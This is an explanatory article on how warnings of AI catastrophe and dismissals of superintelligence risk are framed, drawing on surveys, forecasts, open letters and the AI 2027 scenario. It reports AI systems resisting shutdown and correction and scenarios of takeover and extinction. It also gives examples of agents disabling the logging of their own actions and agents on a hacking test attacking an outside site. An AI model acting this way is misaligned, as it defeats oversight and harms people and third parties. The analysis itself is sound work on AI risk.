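# Public framings of advanced AI risk: dismissal of superintelligence concerns and warnings of catastrophe

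## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses people at most mental work. Some researchers, including people who work at those companies, warn that such systems could kill or disempower humanity. Others answer that the fear is baseless, that the danger is remote, or that spreading the fear is itself harmful. The argument is decades old, but it reached a much wider public in September 2026. That month, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

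Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most such tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any very large-scale harm, including extinction but also a disaster that kills a million people without ending civilisation.

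The basic reasoning behind the worry has two parts. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at all such tasks would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. If its goals differed from what people want, it might resist correction, and people might be unable to correct it.

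Critics dispute every step in the chain, and few people on either side think all the steps have already happened. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's view that current systems cannot cause loss of control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios added that some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had recently acted in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

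### Frames and arguments

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects of it and so suggests how to understand it. The usual starting point is a 1993 article by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, which lists four functions of a frame: defining a problem, naming a cause, passing a moral judgement and proposing a remedy. A single sentence may perform all four or none.

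In an invented example, an AI agent being tested is told to finish a job quickly, and it switches off the program that records its actions. Engineers notice within the hour and shut the agent down. Two newspapers report the incident.

| Function | First newspaper | Second newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People are losing their grip on systems they do not understand | A piece of software had a fault |
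| Cause | Companies are racing each other to build more capable agents | Someone wrote a careless instruction |
| Moral judgement | The company gambled with other people's safety | The company behaved responsibly, because it tested first |
| Remedy | Stop building stronger agents until someone can show how to control them | Fix the instruction and carry on testing |

Both newspapers have reported the incident accurately, but neither has given an argument. An argument offers reasons that could turn out true or false. Here, the relevant reasons would be claims about matters such as how often agents do this, whether more capable agents do it more, and whether engineers would still notice.

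The distinction matters because a frame can persuade people and still be wrong. From the 1950s, tobacco companies presented the link between smoking and cancer as an open scientific question, which helped them delay regulation for years after the evidence was strong. Alarming frames can also be persuasive and wrong. Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not come. Evidence that a message about AI persuades people is therefore not evidence that the message is true.

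### The positions

A warning is a public message that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that people must act to prevent it. Paul Christiano once led work at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. In a typical warning, quoted by Axios in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, in which case "most people could die".

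Dismissals are messages that superintelligence risk needs no special concern. There are two kinds, which rest on nearly opposite views of the technology. In an optimistic dismissal, the reason is that AI will be beneficial and controllable. Someone who holds this view may expect superintelligence within a few years. In a sceptical dismissal, the reason is that superintelligence is not coming, or not soon.

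Expert surveys partly support the sceptic's view and partly challenge it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement around 2050 if it happened. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In October 2026 the trade publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers using a looser definition. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% replied that AGI already exists, though 52.4% thought that reaching it takes a fundamental breakthrough.

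People who hold the remaining position worry mainly about present harms, which are those AI already causes, such as bias, job loss, harm to children or misinformation. Some also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

Concern about present harms fits easily with scepticism about superintelligence. One AI researcher surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence but worried about how people, including "profit-hungry corporations", use far less clever AI. But a person may also think superintelligence is near and still care more about jobs. Other views don't fit these categories well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities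 are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numerical estimates of extinction risk. They do not claim that the true risk is zero, and they want a broader idea of AI safety that is less centred on superintelligence.

Individuals can hold views from both sides too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 48% of those who expected more good than bad from advanced AI also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who expected more bad than good, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. The popular labels fit such people poorly. "Doomer" is a mostly derogatory word for someone who warns of AI catastrophe. An "accelerationist" wants AI developed as fast as possible, and people use the word both to describe themselves and to criticize others.

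### How far experts disagree

The most careful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median rose to 5% and 10%. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall forecast, with neither scenario assumed, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is may therefore come from different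 expectations of how fast it will advance.

Other experts' estimates sound far more alarming, but they include much smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies take no new precautions. A catastrophic outcome could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. The two results are therefore hardly comparable, though both could be described as "the risk of AI catastrophe".

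Neither group was estimating extinction. The usual reference for such estimates is still the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 took part. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

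These results can be framed in different ways. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to superintelligence, cites the 38% as support for a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. An opponent could use the same answers to report that 62% put the chance below 10%. The Cybernews survey has also been reported in different ways. Playtech's headline gave the almost 40% of researchers who want advanced AI slowed down, while *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, led with the more than half who want it slowed or stopped.

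Critics object to the 2023 questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions took a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that four different wordings produced similar answers, with medians of 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. That is a good answer to the suspicion that one odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint, since all four questions ask about extinction or something like it.

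To avoid the problem, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open question in summer 2024 about what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. They present this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is weaker than it looks, because someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, so the 3% is compatible with the results of the 2023 survey. The answers were also so scattered that even the most common worry, malicious use, was named by only 11%.

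The disagreement at the extremes is real, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with proven records in forecasting contests), gave 0.12%. Track records do not settle who is right. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

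The term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the usual way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 10% to 99.9% and warns that the people who gave them do not all mean the same thing by doom. For example, *An International Agreement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute, introducing its automated forecasts, cites an Amodei estimate of 25% and calls it a chance of human extinction.

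### Three ways to study a framing

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different presentations of an issue and then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the text. The method is much less informative about whether the effect lasts or whether it occurs in ordinary life, where people choose what to read and may see the opposing message soon afterward.

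*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) illustrates the limits of a study without random assignment. It surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. But these people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk or none. Kestin and Soares note that some of the rise may reflect respondents' sense of what the speaker hoped to hear.

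A content analysis sorts texts into categories by fixed rules and counts them. It can show what a newspaper or a group of people talks about and how often. It cannot show what readers make of it, or whether any of it is true, and the counts depend on where the analysts draw their lines. The London team's 3% came from this method. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories, which the team reworked into 51 and applied to 3,718 answers. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. "Existential risk" took 3.4% of answers, but separate categories for "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" took 4.0%, 2.0% and 1.0%. Had the team merged all four, the total could have reached about 10%, level with malicious use. (An answer could fall under up to three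 categories, so the true figure might be lower.)

A poll asks a sample of people the same questions and uses their answers to estimate how the whole population would reply. Ideally, the sample resembles that population. A single poll measures opinion at one moment and a series can show change, but neither shows why people answer as they do. Polls about "concern" also measure different things. Many people will say they are worried about AI if asked about it, but the same people may never mention AI when asked to name the country's biggest problem. The second question measures salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important.

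## How warnings of catastrophe present the issue

People who warn of AI catastrophe use a few recurring devices. They collect famous signatures under a short statement, write open letters that make a demand, declare flatly that superintelligence will kill everyone, state a probability, or tell a story with specific dates. Nearly all also use analogies. Most of these devices make a warning stronger in one way but easier to attack in another.

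### Signatures and demands

The best-known signed statement is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

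The center wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know how many others were worried and that everyone else knew it too. The list of names let a researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish point to Hinton. A sentence this short is also easy to repeat. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticize such warnings in *AI going rogue?*, note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament within four months.

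But the sentence doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. Someone who doubts that it could learns only that eminent people disagree, and can judge the claim only by who signed it. The easiest reply is then to attack the signatories. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a natural question when several signatories were selling the technology.

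The signatures also don't show that the signatories agree about much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want nobody to build superintelligence, signed the same statement as Sam Altman, whose company is trying to build it. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 99% could both sign. The Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement by describing the risk in its headline as "on scale with nuclear war", whereas the signatories had only called for similar priority.

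The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* drew a much larger and more unusual coalition in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) highlighted Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

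A statement with such a broad coalition behind it has to leave much unspecified. The institute introduces it with a list of worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, so readers cannot tell from a signature which worry moved the signatory. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who complained mainly about AI that grooms children and makes money from ads. The computer scientist Stuart Russell insisted that the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts "want to ban it".

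The statement also defines superintelligence differently from the press release, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks rather than outperform them on most. If a government ever enforced the prohibition, the choice of definition could determine which systems were legal.

An open letter that makes a specific demand gives people something more definite to argue about. The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) two months before the one-sentence statement. The letter called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It drew 31,810 signatures, compared with 134,015 so far for the 2025 statement.

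To show that a pause was possible, the letter listed other technologies that society had held back: human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them. These precedents are only partly reassuring, since none of the technologies had anything like AI's commercial value.

Silicon Valley ignored the call, as Semafor notes, and because the demand was specific and had a time limit, everyone could see that it had failed. Once six months had passed with neither a pause nor a disaster, a critic could present the letter as a false alarm, although it contained no prediction of a disaster within that time. In 2025 the institute replaced the time limit with conditions. This avoids the problem, but the statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or how much public support is enough.

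The letter also raised nearer-term concerns, such as propaganda and lost jobs, alongside extinction. The first work cited in its notes is a paper that the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote on the dangers of large language models. Later that year, Bender co-wrote an essay in Scientific American urging readers to focus on AI's real harms "over the end-of-humanity hype".

### Certainty, probability and blame

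Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that this is not hyperbole. They expect a sufficiently capable AI to develop goals of its own that conflict with people's, and they think people would easily lose the conflict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome.

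The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is narrower than the title suggests. It applies to superintelligence built with roughly current methods. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict when someone will build it or estimate how likely anyone is to succeed, and they say that people can still prevent the catastrophe.

Their case for not building superintelligence relies heavily on certainty. If building it means certain death, no benefit can justify it, but if the chance of death is 10%, someone can still argue that cures for terrible diseases are worth the risk, or that a few more years of safety research would reduce the chance to 1%.

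A single plausible way out refutes a categorical claim. A reader who finds one may dismiss the whole warning, even though a 20% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming. But Jack Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the book's proposals deserve serious consideration, although he is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction.

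People who warn of catastrophe disagree about how blunt to be. *Book Review*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts moderates with MIRI. The moderates think a cautious tone keeps universities, companies and governments willing to talk to them, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and may respond to a blunt one. Both camps sincerely hold the views they express, and each also believes its own style is better publicity. Experiments on which warnings persuade people can test these beliefs, but most of the argument has not drawn on them.

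Many people who warn of catastrophe state a probability. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger put the risk at above 10% within a decade. Speakers who give a number acknowledge that they may be wrong, and they let listeners compare one risk with another. A number also sounds calculated, but most of these figures sum up a person's judgement and do not come from a model of how extinction would happen. Bareis and colleagues complain that numbers about the future carry an aura of objectivity and turn the people who give them into "experts". That is a fair warning about how audiences may hear them, but with vaguer language, listeners can't tell whether a "significant chance" means 2% or 40%.

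A 10% chance of extinction can also be described as a 90% chance of no extinction, and people may react differently to the two descriptions. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. When the psychologists described that option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

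The table uses Entman's four functions to show what else differs between a categorical warning and a probabilistic one. It compares the book with the 2023 statement, read together with its press release. The statement counts as probabilistic because it describes extinction as a risk rather than a certainty, though it gives no number.

| Function | Yudkowsky and Soares: categorical | Center for AI Safety: probabilistic |
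|---|---|---|
| Problem | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone | Future AI systems could cause human extinction |
| Cause | Companies and countries are racing to build machines smarter than any person | AI is becoming more advanced, and institutions are not ready for it |
| Moral judgement | The people running the race are endangering everyone | People have a duty of foresight, but nobody in particular is at fault |
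| Remedy | Nobody builds it | Guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation, with no call to stop |

The difference in blame helps to explain who could sign. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a text that contained no accusations and no call for them to stop. They could hardly have endorsed the book, whose website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares, who note that they are not experts in international law, sketch how major governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence.

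Probabilistic language can be more forceful than this, however. In the Hardin press release, Russell described superintelligence as a technology that, by its developers' own account, has "a significant chance to cause human extinction", and asked whether it was too much to require adequate safety measures. He does not claim certainty, but he holds the companies responsible and places the burden of proof on them. The mildness of the 2023 statement therefore reflects a choice about whom to include more than uncertainty about the danger. Entman observes that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, and the 2023 statement's most important omission is probably the companies.

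### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how AI could cause a catastrophe, which the signed statements do not. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are especially good at AI research. By early 2026, its methods improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, and in January 2027 a newer system, Agent-2, can triple the pace. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. OpenBrain trains them to follow written principles, but it cannot check whether the training has worked. Chinese spies are planning to steal the model, so the company has little reason to slow down. In one of the story's two endings, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts, AI kills everyone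 by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres.

Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The team said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything.

Adding detail to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to be true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be right, but said that a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is improbable. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be higher, but a reader absorbed in a convincing plot may not notice that each added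 step lowers the probability.

The title "AI 2027" caused a separate problem, because it looks like a prediction for 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 to explain that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have a later median if it has a long tail of later years.

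The forecasts then moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Honest forecasters should revise their forecasts often as evidence arrives, but these revisions also allow newspapers to report that doomsday has been postponed.

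A scenario with dates can at least be checked against events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in August that the world was moving roughly 70–90% as fast as the scenario. They thought its account of early 2026, when AI begins to automate coding, was very accurate. They considered its account of mid-2026 more of a miss, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Their biggest error was expecting AI to become much more salient to the public, when the survey they were using showed no increase.

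The authors assigned these grades themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include. But the grades have some outside support. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the team's models and expected slower progress, found the scenario far-fetched at first, but a year later its forecasters thought many of the specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

None of this tests the prediction of extinction in 2030, because a scenario can be right about coding in 2026 and still be wrong about extinction. The team warned that their forecasts were much less grounded after 2026. Their later models don't test the prediction either, because they estimate when milestones such as the automated coder will arrive, not the probability that AI will kill people. The inputs to these models are also largely judgement. Kokotajlo wrote of guessing the parameters and then calculating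 the results, and was struck that three different methods gave nearly the same answer. The team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming what they already thought.

In Entman's terms, "AI 2027" presented a problem and a cause but no remedy. The team proposed one in a July 2026 essay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the essay recommends an international deal in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, so that the transition takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. The scenario also gave its lead author, Kokotajlo, a political audience. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

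### Analogies

The 2023 statement compares the risk from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expanded on both comparisons in the press release. He wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb was created, and pointed out that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19. These comparisons place AI among dangers that governments already accept as their responsibility, and suggest familiar remedies such as treaties, inspections and preparation.

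Comparisons to pandemics and nuclear weapons are weaker as evidence. Pandemics recur, so epidemiologists can estimate how often they happen. Most nuclear arms control came after the world had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk, and no one has seen the harm it could do. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues that past agreements show that regulating AI is not a crazy idea, but not that it would be easy.

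Yudkowsky's best-known analogy illustrates how a machine could harm people without wanting to, since indifference can be as deadly as malice. He compares the situation to people building a skyscraper where there was once an ant heap. "We're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a ..." he told the journalist Ezra Klein, as quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* The British publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contradicts this point by calling superintelligence a "global suicide bomb", since a suicide bomber does mean to kill.

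The ant heap comparison also assumes that AI will one day be as far above people as people are above ants, which many critics dispute. Newport objects that Yudkowsky spent the interview on what superintelligence would do and never explained how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to a lecture on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*, where other scientists would want to know why the speaker expected dinosaurs at all. A review of the book in Lawfare partly supports the complaint. The review mentions some reasons to think superintelligence is possible, such as that companies could automate AI research and that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones, but it describes the book's real focus as what happens if engineers succeed.

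In the comments, a reader who works on superintelligence safety reversed the dinosaur analogy, arguing that people should be giving talks about fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, nearly all of them thought it possible in principle, and some founders of the field feared it would kill everyone. This version of the analogy is better because it includes the effort that companies are actually making. Newport's essay is also out of date in describing the best coding models as struggling to get beyond basic demonstrations. Lifland and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from AI at about fourfold. They suspect that employees exaggerate, but Kokotajlo's own median estimate is still a twofold speed-up.

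### How much support the claims have

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined the academic version of these warnings. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, for works that combine AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and cut the remaining 188 to 110 after looking at the abstracts and to 81 after a closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared coding sheet with questions about how its authors defined AI, how they estimated dates and probabilities, and which economic, material and political conditions they considered.

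Bareis and colleagues criticized many papers for making bold claims with little support. Authors moved from present-day AI to AGI without defining AGI, and some assumed that machines will become conscious. One expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". Another put a 5% probability on AGI within a few years and assumed that human-level AI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Almost nobody discussed chips, data centres, investment or politics. The philosopher David Thorstad was among the exceptions. He argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he pointed to physical limits and the falling productivity of research. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the scenarios are closer to speculative "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritize.

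The criticism of the papers is believable, but the conclusion about policy goes beyond what the method can support. Bareis and colleagues report their findings as "many papers" or "almost no contribution", without counts, so it is hard to tell how common each fault is. They acknowledge that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and other writing that the databases do not cover. Their search also came before both "AI 2027" and the Yudkowsky and Soares book. The complaint about consciousness misses the main argument. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's reasoning about goals require a capable machine that pursues something, but it need not be aware of anything. The review is also unreliable on the politics. It credits the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring extinction concerns into US policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of those concerns.

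People who warn of catastrophe reply that no one can use past frequencies as evidence for an unprecedented risk. Waiting for a first case of human extinction by AI would not help, because no one would survive to learn from it. The safety researcher who answered Newport argued that people routinely act without proof, such as when they move a space heater away from the curtains. This example is weaker than the researcher's comparison with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because everyone knows from long experience that heaters cause fires. Such an invasion has never happened and no one can prove that it will, but governments still sensibly plan for it.

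The reply refutes the idea that people can ignore a danger because it has no precedent, but it does not show how large the danger is. Taken alone, it would also justify alarm about almost any imaginable disaster. Another of Newport's readers asked whether people should stop sending radio signals into space in case hostile aliens hear them. People who warn of catastrophe need reasons specific to AI to show that it is likely enough to act on, not just possible.

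Some of those reasons now come from observation. The review's corpus includes a 2023 paper on current cases of misalignment by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argued that existing language models and game-playing agents sometimes pursue things their designers did not intend, and that the problem would get harder as systems became more capable. The AI agents whose recent behaviour Axios described are further examples. Such cases are evidence for the early steps of the argument, that developers do not fully determine what their systems pursue and may not notice when something has gone wrong. They are much weaker evidence for the last steps, in which a system permanently escapes correction and people die as a result.

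## How dismissals of superintelligence risk present the issue

Dismissals of superintelligence risk take several forms, some optimistic and some sceptical. Each depends on a premise, and by late 2026 there was useful evidence about most of these premises.

### Benefits and control

The best-known optimistic dismissal is "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that the investor Marc Andreessen published in June 2023. According to a summary by the trade site NAB Amplify, Andreessen considers AI at least as important as electricity and microchips, and concludes that people have a moral obligation to develop it. He expects AI to tutor children, assist professionals and speed up progress in medicine. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he added that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. Guzman (2023) points out in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will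 ‘eat the world’* that Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. These investments give him a stake in the debate, though they don't make his argument wrong.

The argument about lives deserves to be taken seriously, but the benefits alone don't justify dismissing the risk. Suppose advanced AI could prevent 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and a more cautious approach would delay it by ten years. During the delay, 100 million people would die whom AI could have saved, equal to 1.25% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept it for a much smaller reduction. Andreessen's argument therefore also requires that the risk be tiny or that delay barely reduce it.

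His argument also requires the benefits to depend on the dangerous kind of AI. Newport notes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the systems that study proteins and drive cars have very little to do with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. A ban on superintelligence could leave such systems alone, though it would give up any discoveries that only superintelligence could make.

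Andreessen (2023) bases his low estimate of the risk on the claim that people own and control AI, "like any other technology". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports his view that the fear of AI killing humanity is a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will come alive and hate people, but not to Bostrom's argument, which concerns goals rather than instincts.

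The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes a better case because he describes how engineers would keep control. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed a machine that chooses actions to minimize a cost function. Engineers would fix part of this function in advance, and the machine could not change that part by learning. The fixed part could include safety rules, such as a heavy penalty for injuring someone. LeCun expects engineers to improve AI's safeguards gradually, as they did with jet engines.

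This requires that early mistakes be small enough to learn from and that engineers can define harm well. Today's LLMs also do not have LeCun's design, but he is not worried about them because he thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence. If he is wrong, the machines that companies are building could reach that level without the safeguards he describes.

The evidence from 2026 on whether people will keep control of AI is mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

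Newport blames OpenAI for the attack. In his account, the company took a common type of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies behind poor barriers. If so, OpenAI could have controlled the agents and failed to. That still weakens the optimistic dismissal, which depends on companies using the safeguards they have even when they are in a hurry.

### Out of reach of current methods

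Newport dismisses warnings about superintelligence because, he writes, "we have no idea how to create such machines." He was responding to Anthropic employees who had warned the day before that their technology could kill billions of people. He doubts that anyone knows whether superintelligence is possible. If it is, he thinks it is many key innovations away, and that making LLMs bigger will not be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will help invent whatever is missing. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea from the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical details.

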